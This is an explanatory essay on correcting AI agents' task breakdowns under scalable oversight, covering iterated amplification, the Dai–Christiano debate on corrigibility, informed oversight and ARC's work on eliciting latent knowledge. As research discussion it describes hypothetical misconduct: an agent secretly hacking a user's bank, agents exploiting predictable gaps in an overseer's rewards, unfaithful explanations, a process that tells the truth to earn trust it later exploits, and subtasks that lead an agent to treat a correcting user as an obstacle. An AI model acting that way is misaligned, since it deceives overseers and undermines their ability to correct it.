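# Correcting how AI agents break down tasks when they cannot explain why

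## What task breakdowns are and why some agents cannot explain theirs

A task breakdown is the set of smaller tasks an agent splits a task into, along with their order and the way the agent combines their results. Research papers usually call it a decomposition. An AI agent here is a program that takes a series of actions towards a goal, and most current ones run on a language model. Splitting the work lets an agent take on jobs too long for a single pass. It can also help the overseer, the person who checks the agent's work (sometimes with AI help), because smaller pieces are easier to judge.

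That help depends on a good breakdown. When the breakdown is bad, the overseer has to correct it. A correction here is any signal intended to change what the agent does, whether a takeover, an edit, a score, a comment or a changed explanation. Correcting is simplest when the agent can say why it split the job as it did, but many agents cannot. An opaque agent is one whose behaviour people can observe but whose reasons they cannot reliably read from its words or from its internals, the numbers inside the model. Correcting such agents' breakdowns is a problem in scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety concerned with supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check.

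### The parts of a breakdown

The simplest breakdown is a tree. The parent task is at the top, with its subtasks below it, and a combining step turns the subtasks' answers into an answer to the parent. Any subtask can have subtasks of its own. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. A person might split the choice into comparing how useful the designs are, comparing what they cost and searching each for risks. Comparing usefulness then splits into forecasting how many people will ride, estimating how often the system will break down, and so on. The combining step takes judgment as well as arithmetic, because somebody has to decide how much money a gain in usefulness is worth.

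The agent turns a question Q into subquestions Q₁, …, Qₖ, obtains their answers A₁, …, Aₖ, and computes the final answer A = C(Q, A₁, …, Aₖ), where C is the combining step.

Current agents often produce plans that are less tidy than a tree. In *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026), a language-model planner turns the task into a directed acyclic graph, in which one subtask can depend on several others and feed several more, as long as no chain of them loops back. The main agent in *DynaFlow* (2026) first decides whether to split the task at all. If so, it writes a JavaScript program that sets out the helper agents' roles, the stages and what depends on what. In *E³-Orch* (2026), an orchestrator, the model that hands out the work, plans in rounds. In each round it sets a milestone, splits that into subtasks, gathers the results and decides whether to start another round. The same faults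 can occur in all of these plans, and a tree is easier to picture.

These systems write their own task breakdowns. The planner in *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* learns from the results of its executed plans, and the orchestrator in *AOrchestra* (2026) can improve its breakdowns from past experience. This kind of training favours plans that turn out well, whether or not the model could explain them.

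### Three faults

An invented example makes the possible faults concrete. Someone asks an agent whether to trust the result of a drug trial. The trial put 1,000 patients on the drug and 1,000 on a placebo, and its report claims that 60% of the drug group improved, against 50% of the placebo group. The agent creates four subtasks:

- Did chance decide which patients got the drug?
- Did patients and doctors stay unaware of who was taking it?
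- Is the reported difference too large to put down to luck?
- Did the researchers report the outcome that they had named before the trial began?

The answer to each is yes, every yes is correct, and the agent concludes that the result deserves trust.

It has left out checking who dropped out. In this trial, 300 people left the drug group and 50 left the placebo group. The report's percentages cover only those who stayed, of whom 420 of 700 improved on the drug and 475 of 950 improved on the placebo. If none of the people who left improved, the rates for everyone who started are 42% on the drug and 47.5% on the placebo, so the drug looks worse than the placebo.

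A breakdown like this can fail in three ways. An answer fault is a wrong answer to a single subtask, such as reporting that chance decided who got the drug when the doctors chose. A combination fault is a wrong conclusion from correct sub-answers. For example, the agent correctly finds that the researchers switched to a different outcome halfway through, but calls the trial sound because it passed three of the four checks. A breakdown fault is a missing or misstated subtask. The agent might leave out the drop-outs, or ask whether the report *describes* the assignment as random instead of whether it *was* random.

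We can tell a breakdown fault from a combination fault by imagining a second trial identical to the first except that nobody dropped out. The four sub-answers are the same for both trials, but only the second trial's result is trustworthy. No combining step that uses only those four answers can tell the trials apart, so the list of sub-questions has to be fixed instead.

Breakdown faults are also the hardest to see. An overseer can check an answer by redoing the subtask, and can check a combination by reasoning forward from the sub-answers, but an omitted subtask leaves nothing to redo. Even a full log is of limited use. The workflow tool in *DynaFlow* returns a trace with the status and output of every call to a helper agent, but the trace has no entry for a helper that was never called. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives an example where a subtask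 would be easy to omit. A person splits the task of defending a computer network into considering attacks on the servers, considering attacks on the routers, and considering how the two might interact. Without the last subtask, the plan would still look complete because it covers every piece of equipment.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how well people notice this sort of gap by showing them diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. The diagrams had between four and eight branches, among them a weak battery, a defective fuel system and "all other problems". Both college students and experienced garage mechanics were "quite insensitive" to what the researchers had left out. When a branch is removed, people should move its share of the cases into "all other problems", but they move too little of it. A later experiment, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled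 Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject moved more of it, but still not enough.

These people were judging how likely various failures were, not checking an agent, so the results apply only by analogy. An overseer may do worse than the analogy suggests, because the car diagrams had a branch that openly prompted people to think about what was missing, and the agent's list of four has no such prompt.

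### Three ways of being unable to explain

An overseer who suspects a gap will naturally ask the agent why it chose those four checks. The exchange can go wrong in several ways, some more misleading than others.

The agent may produce no explanation. For example, it may output four subtasks, then repeat them when the overseer asks for a reason. This is frustrating, but the overseer at least knows that they don't have an explanation.

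The agent may instead give an unfaithful explanation, one that sounds right but doesn't name the factors that produced the output. For example, it might say that its four checks are standard in medical research, when it chose four because lists of four had tended to score well in training. An overseer who believes this will argue about medical standards, which won't correct the agent's habit of stopping at four. Researchers have tried to measure how often language models give unfaithful explanations.

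Or the agent's reasons may not correspond to any concept the overseer has. Christiano and colleagues expected that a trained model might not work through separate pieces, and might instead learn heuristics that treat a problem "holistically". A model that had processed many trial reports could respond to a combination of features that tends to accompany problems but that statisticians have no word for. Asking it to be more honest or more detailed would not help much, since the overseer would lack the concepts to understand the details. This was a conjecture about what training could produce, and their experiments did not look for an example.

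### People cannot always explain either

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone can use but cannot put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summarized the idea as "we can know more than we can tell". People do skilled work that they cannot describe, and they tell apart things that look nearly alike without being able to name the difference. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, accepted this point and argued that people also give confident accounts of mental events to which they may have no access.

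Some of their evidence came from an experiment the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hard solution was to fix a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked casually past and set a cord moving, and the person typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Maier asked straight away how the idea had come. "It just dawned on me," people told him. One participant, a psychology professor, described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. When Maier kept questioning people, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord, and even they may not have been remembering what happened. Maier had given some people a useless hint beforehand, twirling a weight on a cord, and all of them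 credited that hint and denied that the real one had helped.

In one of their own studies, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. No one mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs, some of which the researchers had chosen to influence later answers. Students who had learnt "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. The word pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers, from 10% to 20%, yet students almost never gave them as a reason, saying instead that their mothers used Tide or that they liked the box.

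The researchers described the word study to people who had not taken part and asked them how strongly each word pair would affect each answer. Their guesses resembled the students' reports, and both were slightly negatively correlated with the real effects. Since outsiders could produce similar accounts from a description alone, the students' accounts need not have rested on any memory of answering. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their responses using a theory of what would plausibly cause them. On this view, a self-report is correct when the true cause is noticeable and plausible. This limits how much an overseer can rely on an agent's explanations, because overseers mostly ask for reasons when an agent has done something odd, and the true cause may not be an obvious one.

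The studies have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson listed. The researchers deliberately picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The influence being tested may have been only one of several causes, and people may have been right to call another more important. The studies also did not show that people can never report accurately. They might do so with coaching, for instance, or if someone interrupted them in mid-thought. More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) has argued that sceptics misread the stocking study because they expect introspection to reveal the causes of a decision, when it should reveal the process of deciding. That may well rescue introspection philosophically, but it is less useful to the overseer, who wants to know what caused the agent to leave out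 the drug trial's drop-outs.

Tacit knowledge affects the overseer as much as the agent. A statistician who has read hundreds of trial reports may look at the four subtasks and know that the list is wrong, but be unable to say what it lacks. Ought, a non-profit that studied whether people can do complex thinking in small separate pieces, raised a similar worry in a 2018 talk about people who check politicians' claims. They seem to adjust opaque internal models a little at a time, using heuristics that they find difficult to verbalise. Methods for drawing out such knowledge are collectively called *cognitive task analysis*. *Development and application of a multi-modal task analysis to support intelligent tutoring* describes their aim as capturing the decisions and analyses that an observer cannot see directly. These methods take work, however, and an overseer may have to correct a breakdown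 before anyone has applied them. The overseer and the agent may therefore both be unable to give a reason.

### How training can remove the breakdown

One response to unexplained breakdowns is to let people supply them. Iterated amplification, the scheme that Christiano and colleagues proposed, has a person answer hard questions by splitting them among copies of a model, and then trains the model to imitate the result. They call the person H and the model X, and they write Amplify^H(X) for the person and several copies of the model working together. Four processes run side by side:

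1. H takes a question, writes a subquestion and gets an answer to it from X. After a fixed number of these, H writes an answer to the original question. The system stores the whole record.
2. A second model, H′, learns from those records to predict which subquestions H asks and how H combines the answers. This spares the person from having to do it thousands of times more.
3. H′ and copies of X answer many further questions in the same manner, which yields pairs of questions and final answers.
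4. X learns from the pairs to give the final answer directly.

The last process is distillation, which means training one model to reproduce directly the output of a slower process made of many steps.

At first the model, X, answers at random and gives the person, H, no useful help. H can still answer the easiest questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then split slightly harder questions into easy ones that X can answer. X learns the answers to the harder questions too, and the range of questions it can answer grows. X can keep learning because H with several copies of X always does a little better than X alone.

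One of the five test problems is a small example of the mechanism. The model is given a rule σ that sends each of up to 64 items to another item, and must find where item x ends up after k applications of the rule. To find where x goes after 32 applications, H asks where it goes after 16, gets an item y, and asks where y goes after 16, so σ³²(x) = σ¹⁶(σ¹⁶(x)). Once X has learnt the answers for 16 applications, it can learn those for 32, and eventually it gives them directly, without showing the two steps.

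The scheme worked on all five problems. It was at worst modestly slower than ordinary training on correct answers and used about twice the computation per question. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification called on H between 6,000 and 24,000 times, depending on the problem. But H was a hand-written algorithm, not a person, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments do not show whether people can break down interesting real tasks. It is also disputed whether the scheme would preserve human judgement through many rounds.

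Task breakdowns are attractive for oversight because people endorse each step. Ought, which worked on the same idea, argued that a bad outcome would then have to come through a series of steps that people had approved, and that this was a better starting point than training on results alone. Ought acknowledged that this is far from a guarantee. The drug trial shows one reason, since an overseer could approve all four subtasks and the conclusion too.

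Distillation then removes the steps themselves. If each question splits into two, the full tree has on the order of 2ⁿ nodes after n rounds, which is far too many to write out, so the tree only exists implicitly. A stored record shows one level of it, with sub-answers that came whole from X, and the finished model lacks even that. Christiano and colleagues write that the breakdown is "discarded as an artifact of training" and that the model's learnt procedure will generally not mirror it. They see this as a strength because solving an interesting problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole. Ought likewise describes the distilled model as a large neural network that copies the tree's inputs and outputs but none of its individual steps.

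Suppose the people who trained such a model had always split drug trials into the same four checks, and the distilled model gives a verdict of yes on the trial with 300 missing patients. During training, a statistician could have read the four subtasks and perhaps felt that something was missing, but now there is no list to read. The overseer can ask the model to write one, and it may well write a sensible list that even mentions drop-outs, but nothing in the training ties that list to how the model reached its verdict.

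## Whether a person must understand an agent's reasons to correct it

An overseer can tell a distilled model that its verdict on the drug trial is wrong without knowing how the model reached it. People have disagreed since at least 2018 about whether that is enough to correct the model or whether the overseer must find out what it was actually doing. Much of the argument has come from Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, and Paul Christiano, the first author of the iterated amplification paper. Dai doubts that people can safely teach an agent things they know but cannot state. Christiano thinks an overseer can do without much of that knowledge as long as the agent keeps accepting correction.

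Dai and Christiano both call an agent that accepts correction *corrigible*, but at first they meant different things by the word, which caused some of the confusion between them. Dai meant an agent that is good at helping the user and keeping the user in control. Christiano meant one that tries to do these things, however well or badly it does them.

### Small pieces or whole tasks

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano addresses the danger that messages can manipulate the people who read them. He calls a sequence of messages an attack if it makes someone stop cooperating, as a clever argument for sabotaging the project might. Adding more people doesn't help if they all read the same argument. He proposes splitting every question until each person sees only something too simple to contain an attack.

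He defines the complexity of a question Q as k(Q) = −log μ(Q), where μ(Q) is the probability that he would produce Q if someone asked him for a random question. The scheme works if people can split every question into pieces less complex than the simplest attack. A piece is simpler than its parent question when many parents could have produced it. For example, "When did this happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the consequences of the Spanish flu. He roughly calculates that if each question has 16 subquestions, no single parent can account for more than 1/32 of the probability, which means each subquestion must omit about five bits of information about where it came from.

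Christiano estimated roughly how simple questions must be to keep out attacks. A person who writes a question every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people produce two million. He guessed that testers hunting for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times more often than chance. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack, but unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. These figures are intuitions about a careful, well-briefed AI researcher, and he expected someone to find a better definition of complexity than his.

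People need the context that each piece leaves out in order to use much of what they know. Dai gave the example of a fluent translator, who can use what they have learnt from long experience only by reading a sentence and translating it. If nobody may look at the whole sentence, that skill can't be used. Christiano accepted this. He wrote that the translations would get worse, and that after enough rounds the system might know no French at all and fall back on advice such as consulting a dictionary. He called the result an "impoverished overseer" and proposed to go on splitting tasks anyway.

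Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, replied that the loss would also reach the skill of splitting tasks. His argument runs as follows:

1. Someone who splits up a request has to work out what it means, know how to carry it out, and try to help while keeping the user in control.
2. People do all of this partly with knowledge that is closed to introspection. They form a picture of the user and weigh the request against the user's wider values, and they can do so properly only when they see the request whole.
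3. If several people share the work of splitting a request, for safety or because the request is too long for one person, none of them sees it whole, and the knowledge drops out.
4. The system that remains is too literal. Noticing that a sentence has two meanings itself takes a good grasp of the language, so the system will misread requests without realising it.
5. Showing people whole requests would bring the knowledge back, but it would also expose them to attacks.
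6. The system cannot escape by learning from outside experts later. Large pieces might corrupt the experts, and small ones would leave out what they know.

Dai concluded that he could see no safe way for an AI to learn corrigibility.

The argument depends heavily on the second step, which Dai supports by analogy with translation and by introspection. The third is easier to test, and the discussion under his post contains a small trial. The test sentence said that "some of the undisciplined children" in a man's class couldn't sit still for longer than a few seconds. This can mean that certain of these children couldn't sit still, or that undisciplined children in the class tended to be unable to sit still. The proposed procedure cuts the sentence in two at every possible point, lists the plausible meanings of each half, and asks how plausible each combination is. It finds one reading quickly,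 but to find the other it might need a very large search through a database of usage, or a deliberate search for nearby meanings. Working in small pieces may therefore recover some of what a fluent reader brings to a sentence, but only with much more work.

A statistician has to see the drug trial's four checks together, beside the whole report, to sense that something is missing. If four people each receive one check, none of them can sense the gap. But the whole report might also include a persuasive paragraph from the manufacturer on why the drop-outs don't matter. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* calls these two arrangements high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight. A high-bandwidth overseer takes any request in ordinary language, while a low-bandwidth overseer sees only inputs from a limited set.

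### Mistakes that the agent lets people fix

Dai asked about an AI that is told to make money and secretly hacks into the user's bank, not knowing that the user would think this wrong. Christiano replied that this would be a failure of competence. The agent would be incorrigible if it hid the hacking *because* it knew the user would otherwise correct it, or if it cut back the usual ways of asking for feedback. He thought an agent could more plausibly avoid doing either, since both require specific actions, but that nobody can build an agent that never misunderstands.

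He hoped for a "basin of attraction", in which an agent that starts out corrigible and competent enough would help people notice its remaining faults, and each correction would bring it closer to what they want. On this view, an overseer can still correct the agent with much less information. If the agent leaves drop-outs out of its checks because it has never learnt that they matter, it will add them when someone tells it to, and the overseer doesn't have to know what heuristic produced the original four checks.

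Subtasks that look harmless can also produce an agent that resists correction. Christiano's example is a system that asks "What does the user want?", gets back a description V of the user's values, and then asks "What behavior is best according to those values?" V will contain errors, but the behavior that scores best on V takes no account of the chance that V is wrong. Such a system sees no value in checking with the user, and a user who interferes is an obstacle. He recommended asking instead what to do given that V is the best guess about the user's values, which leaves a reason to check. He worried even about "What is the fastest way to make the user some toast?" unless the same step also looked for the method's drawbacks. To avoid these faults in the breakdown, whoever writes the subtasks has to understand which kinds of question lead to resistance, and Christiano said that no theory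 of this existed yet. His position therefore still requires people to understand the task breakdown, though not every heuristic behind it.

Critics also doubted that mistakes would stay correctable. Alex Zhu, who took part in the discussion, described trying to help a very awkward friend who brought slips of paper with clever replies on dates and read from them when he had nothing to say. Zhu could easily tell him to stop, but found it much harder to convey what was wrong with it so that he would avoid all mistakes of that kind. An agent with very different concepts from ours might be similarly hard to teach, and Zhu expected that in open-ended work one of its well-meant mistakes could be catastrophic before anyone could correct it. Christiano agreed that people have a great deal of knowledge they cannot state, but he thought subtle, well-meant catastrophes would be quite rare, though possible.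 His argument assumes, for example, that an AI able to devise a plan that kills someone can also notice that the plan does so, and will at least stop to check. He expected that researchers could test some of these assumptions, but that others would need work even to state clearly.

### Informed oversight

Tolerating mistakes only makes sense if the agent isn't concealing anything, and ordinary training can accidentally reward concealment. Arbital's *Informed oversight* formalizes the problem. An agent A proposes an action y, and a smarter overseer B gives it a reward B(y), which is an estimate of the action's real value to the overseer, U(y). The estimate is *efficient* relative to A if A cannot predict which way it will be wrong. In that case A does best by choosing what is really valuable, but if A can predict the errors, it does best by exploiting them.

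Suppose the agent has noticed that 300 people left the drug group. It can submit the usual four checks, which the overseer would rate 8 out of 10, or a list that adds the drop-outs, which the overseer would rate 7 because it takes longer to read. Given what the agent knows, the shorter list is worth perhaps 2, but submitting it gets a higher score. Training can therefore push the agent toward the shorter list even if it has no plan to deceive.

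Informed oversight aims to close this gap by giving the overseer everything the agent knows about how good the proposed action is. Greater intelligence alone doesn't close it, since even a brilliant critic can mistake a copied painting for an original if the artist has seen the source and the critic hasn't. *Informed oversight* considers letting the overseer see the agent's thought processes as well as its action, but the overseer then needs to understand something about how the agent's mind works. Another suggestion is to increase the agent's reward according to how informative its explanation is. Saunders objects in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that a good explanation sometimes lowers the overseer's opinion of the action. The agent in the drug trial would gain a little reward for mentioning the drop-outs but lose more when the overseer saw what they meant for its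 list.

### Rejecting whatever nobody understands

A simpler policy is to give a low score to any action whose rationale the overseer can't follow. This limits the agent to the overseer's level for a while, but amplification is supposed to keep raising that level, so perhaps the policy only delays the agent's progress.

Christiano thought the delay could be permanent. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, he imagines an AI that wants to build a particle accelerator a certain way and supports this with a physics argument that people can't understand. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse because they don't understand it. If they always refuse, they give up many things AI could do for them. Amplification may not make this policy workable, because by the time the overseer has worked out why one useful action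 succeeds, the agent will be capable of others that are harder to explain. Developers who accept such actions will then have more capable systems than those who don't.

It is also unclear what the policy forbids. Every action has some consequences that people understand and many that they don't, so "only accept what we understand" can't mean understanding all of them. The policy wouldn't catch the drug trial's missing check either, because an overseer can understand the reason for each of the four checks that are included.

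The overseer could instead ask how much they would approve of the action if they had thought of it themselves. People do act on their own plans without foreseeing every consequence. But this test is less safe for an agent's plans, because a person who works out a sophisticated plan usually knows why it should succeed. An agent trained on approval has in effect searched many plans for ones the overseer likes, and that search can select a plan precisely because the overseer cannot see its flaw. If the overseer knew what the agent knew, the test would be about as safe for the agent's plans as for the overseer's own.

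### A reasoner who is right and cannot say how

In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu (2019) used the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan to test how far amplification could go. In HCH, the ideal that amplification aims at, a person answers questions by consulting copies of themselves, who can each consult further copies. Ramanujan once heard a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The puzzle was to find the house x for which the house numbers to its left and right have the same total. He replied at once with a continued fraction that solved all puzzles of this kind. When asked how, he said that he had known the answer was a continued fraction, had asked himself which one, and "the answer came to my mind".

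Ramanujan's answer is much easier to check than to find. The two totals are equal when x² = n(n+1)/2, and n = 288 with x = 204 gives 41,616 on both sides of the equation. Ramanujan left nearly 3,900 results, and mathematicians have since proved almost all of them. Zhu accepted that people could verify such results by breaking the reasoning into explicit steps, but he doubted that explicit steps could reproduce the intuition that found them, because he knew of no later mathematician who had reasoned in Ramanujan's style.

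Zhu thought it necessary to reproduce the intuition because of a standard Christiano had proposed, *ascription universality*. Informally, a team of people is universal if it is better informed than any computation slightly less powerful than itself. We find out what the team believes by asking it. We credit the computation with any beliefs that someone could reasonably read into it, as an observer might credit a chess program with beliefs about the rules of chess. The team is better informed if, after hearing both estimates of some quantity, we would trust the team's, whatever else we learnt about the two. The team doesn't have to be more accurate on every question, because even learning a true fact can make some estimates less accurate.

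Christiano called the definition preliminary. It also depends on who is judging, since a judge who knows chemistry won't defer to a team that doesn't. A team that saw only small inputs would lack some of the judge's knowledge, so the definition is subject to the same loss of knowledge that Dai had complained about.

In a comment on Zhu's post, Dai guessed that the team would have to reverse-engineer a theorem-prover that worked like Ramanujan, find out why its methods succeed, and then reason in the same way. He saw no reason why this should be quick. The work needed could grow faster than linearly with the program's running time, or even faster than any fixed power of it. The team might first need a new theory of logical uncertainty, that is, of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

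Dai added a second analogy. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a model's numbers in small steps to improve its score. If the overseer understands everything the model is doing at every step, training amounts to programming the model by hand, one small change at a time, and programmers have more efficient methods than that. If hand-programming could match machine learning, nobody would need machine learning, so he suspected that a system overseen this closely would fall behind.

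Christiano answered that the overseer needs to know which facts the model "knows", which is less than understanding everything it does. He gave the example of linear regression, which fits a straight-line formula to data. Running a regression is much easier than designing such a formula by hand, yet the finished formula probably contains no information that the person using it lacks. So training can save a lot of work without leaving the overseer less informed. For the drug trial, the overseer would need to learn that the model has information about the drop-outs and what that information implies, but not how the model's internal features combine to give a verdict.

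The regression example undermines the nudging analogy for simple models. It doesn't address the concern about how much effort complicated models take to understand, because a formula with a few coefficients is about as easy to read as a model gets. The prover that reasons like Ramanujan is the hard case, and the example doesn't show how much effort it would take to learn what that prover knows.

### What a good record cannot show

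People came to trust Ramanujan partly because his results kept turning out to be true. An overseer could treat an opaque agent the same way, checking its work where possible and trusting the rest if the record is good. Dai objected that a process that is always right and one that is right only where someone can check will have the same record.

Suppose an overseer has three hypotheses about an agent that reviews drug trials. It may be always right, right wherever someone can check it but unreliable elsewhere, or right 90% of the time everywhere. The agent then passes 100 independent checks.

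| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of passing all 100 | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 30% | 1 | 75% |
| Right wherever someone can check | 10% | 1 | 25% |
| Right 90% of the time everywhere | 60% | 0.00003 | 0.004% |

The checks almost rule out the careless agent, which was the most likely of the three at the start, but they don't help distinguish the other two. Every result was certain under both, so the odds between them stay at 3 to 1 and would still be 3 to 1 after 10,000 more checks. If the overseer had initially thought these two equally likely, each would end up at about 50%, the figure Dai had in mind. He added that amplification has to rely on judgements like this repeatedly. If a system depends on ten separate processes, and each independently has a 75% chance of being always right, the chance that all ten are is below 6%.

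Random checks help only with cases that someone can check. If the overseer can audit any trial with enough effort, auditing a random sample will expose an agent that behaves well only on the easy trials. Some cases cannot be checked at all, and for those the probabilities in the table come from the overseer's prior beliefs.

Christiano asked where the 50% had come from. He would give a higher prior to "this process outputs true statements" than to "this process outputs true statements just where I can check them", because the first hypothesis is simpler, and he saw nothing wrong with trusting an intuition because it works. He also thought that errors in the unchecked cases would probably not be catastrophic in themselves. They become catastrophic when the process has its own aims and is telling the truth now to earn trust that it will later exploit. A good record is then part of the strategy,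 so the overseer has to know what is going on inside the process.

### Heuristics with no visible structure

Christiano expected that amplification would sometimes have to use a heuristic that "works well empirically, but has no detectable internal structure". He imagined a random circuit of 20 logic gates sealed in a box, so that people see only its inputs and outputs. At some point they can only guess and check, and no alignment technique can avoid this. He thought the main danger was a heuristic that pursues goals, and he argued that such a heuristic must have *some* internal structure for an overseer to find.

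A structure can exist without anyone being able to find it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, has since worked on this problem. ARC's *ELK prize results* discusses attempts to train a "reporter", a component that answers questions about what a model knows. The reporter may learn to translate the model's knowledge, or it may learn to predict what a person would believe and say that. Some proposals tried to expose the second kind of reporter by adapting it to other tasks, which should be easier for one kind than for the other. ARC's counterexample is a reporter whose code has been deliberately scrambled. Many cryptographers think a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can use it except by running it. Ordinary training might never produce such a reporter, but a worst-case argument has to allow for it.

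*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, in which one researcher speaks for himself, describes ARC's current aim of watching a model's training and recording structure as it forms, before it can become unreadable. ARC's rule for judging a model is never to assume that its unseen behaviour resembles its seen behaviour. The researcher illustrates this with a problem in which each number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If 100 random numbers include 60 scores of +1 and 40 of −1, the usual estimate treats the sample as typical and gives 20/100, or 0.2. ARC's kind of estimate starts from an argument that the scores should balance and that one number's score gives no information about another's. It therefore counts the 100 known scores and assumes the rest average zero, which gives 20/2³⁰,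 or about 0.00000002.

For an agent, this means that 100 good answers show only that those 100 were good, and confidence about the others has to come from an account of how the agent works. That account can also be wrong, and any error in it can carry over to the estimate. The researcher acknowledges that ARC has no clear definition of the "mechanistic" understanding it wants. ARC also hopes to detect when a model's answer looks good for the wrong reasons, but he writes that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he can't say how it would work.

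### Where the two sides part

Dai and Christiano agree on more than their exchanges suggest. Dai now accepts that they were using "corrigible" differently, and Christiano accepts that breaking a task into small pieces loses knowledge and that people will have to use some heuristics they can't explain. Neither thinks a good track record is enough when the agent may be pursuing its own goals.

Christiano and Dai still disagree about how many resources it takes to learn what an agent knows. Christiano needs a team that can do this with only slightly more resources than the agent uses. He was cautiously optimistic about it, though he worried most about opaque computations that work without a clear reason. Dai thinks the step could take so many resources that developers who skip it would outcompete those who don't. They also disagree about how much damage an agent that honestly tries to help will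 do while it still understands people badly. Christiano treats these mistakes as a separate, smaller problem because the agent will accept correction afterwards. Dai doubts that an agent with a poor understanding of people will know when it needs correcting, and an overseer who works from small pieces of the task may not notice either.

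## Getting the agent's work into steps a person can check

An overseer who works from pieces of a task depends heavily on how the task is divided. Dividing it involves four decisions: who writes the breakdown, how small the steps are, whether the agent answers each subtask without seeing the others, and whether the overseer sees the plan before the agent acts on it or as it acts.

### Who writes the breakdown

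If a person writes the breakdown, nobody has to ask the agent what its steps were. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) took this approach to summarizing whole novels, where checking a summary normally means reading the book. A program cuts the book into passages, and a language model from the GPT-3 family summarizes each one. The program then joins the summaries in groups of about a dozen, and the model summarizes each group. This repeats until one summary covers the whole book. Books of several hundred thousand words took three rounds of joining.

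People trained the model by writing sample summaries for single steps, and later by choosing between pairs of the model's summaries. They judged each summary only against the text the model received for that step, so they never had to read the whole book. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting feedback without breaking the task into steps would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

For the final test, two people read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020, each wrote a summary, and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, but on average they were significantly worse than the human summaries. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single step, because errors from each round carried into the next. Someone who compares a summary only with its immediate input can approve every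 step and still miss an error that entered two rounds earlier. They can look for such errors by tracing a doubtful sentence back down the tree to the original passage.

The fixed rule also removes context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance, but the model reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues gave the model summaries of earlier passages to reduce such mistakes, but these couldn't help with a detail in a mystery that only becomes important later. They also wouldn't help with a love affair that builds through hints too small to appear in any chapter summary. Missing the love affair is a breakdown fault, because no subtask involves looking for the hints.

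A fixed rule works for summarizing because all the subtasks are alike. Few other jobs are so uniform, and most current agents write their own breakdowns, which can adapt to the task and require no effort from the overseer. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, built an agent called PISTA that works through a spreadsheet task one visible step at a time. Four participants said its steps resembled how they would have done the task. This helped some of them notice when the agent did something unexpected, but one said they had gone ahead because the steps matched. That is risky if the overseer and the agent have the same blind spot. A statistician who would have forgotten the drug trial's drop-outs won't notice that the agent's list omits them too.

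A model can also learn to write breakdowns for the benefit of the person checking them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, took programs that GPT-4 had written for contest problems and divided each into pieces with their own subtasks. They defined the *assistive value* of a breakdown as

η(A_d) = ∫₀ᵀ eval(A_dᵗ) dt

Here A_d is the divided program, A_dᵗ is that program after a person has spent time t repairing it, eval is the share of test cases it passes, and T is the total time allowed. Suppose a program passes 40% of its tests and someone has an hour to fix it. If one breakdown lets them find and fix the fault after 40 minutes, its value is 0.4 × 40 + 1 × 20 = 36. If another lets them do so after 10 minutes, its value is 0.4 × 10 + 1 × 50 = 54. Both lead to a correct program, but the second scores higher because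 the person fixed it sooner.

To learn what raises this value, Wen and colleagues had programmers repair breakdowns and then write down what had helped or hindered them. From these breakdowns, they chose five pairs in which one had clearly worked better than the other, and put the pairs into a language model's prompts as examples. With no other training for the task, the model uses the examples to criticize a draft breakdown, rewrite it, and rank the resulting candidates.

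Thirty programmers, 11 of them experts, then spent a total of 177 hours on repairs. Non-experts fully repaired 63.3% of the programs with the learnt breakdowns, compared with 30% of the undivided programs. Experts repaired 90% with the breakdowns and 56.7% without them. With the breakdowns, non-experts took 12 minutes instead of 40 to pass an average of 68% of test cases. The breakdowns helped most on hard problems and little on easy ones.

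Some of these breakdowns made omissions easier to see. In one program, the model wrote separate functions for two special cases, zero piles and equal piles, and people quickly realised that a third was missing. The drug trial's four checks have the same kind of gap, so laying out similar checks side by side might help there too.

When Wen and colleagues showed people two breakdowns and asked which was more helpful, without having them do the repairs, they chose the better one 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. GPT-4 chose correctly 78.1% of the time after seeing examples. An overseer's preference for a plan is therefore weak evidence that the plan is easy to correct.

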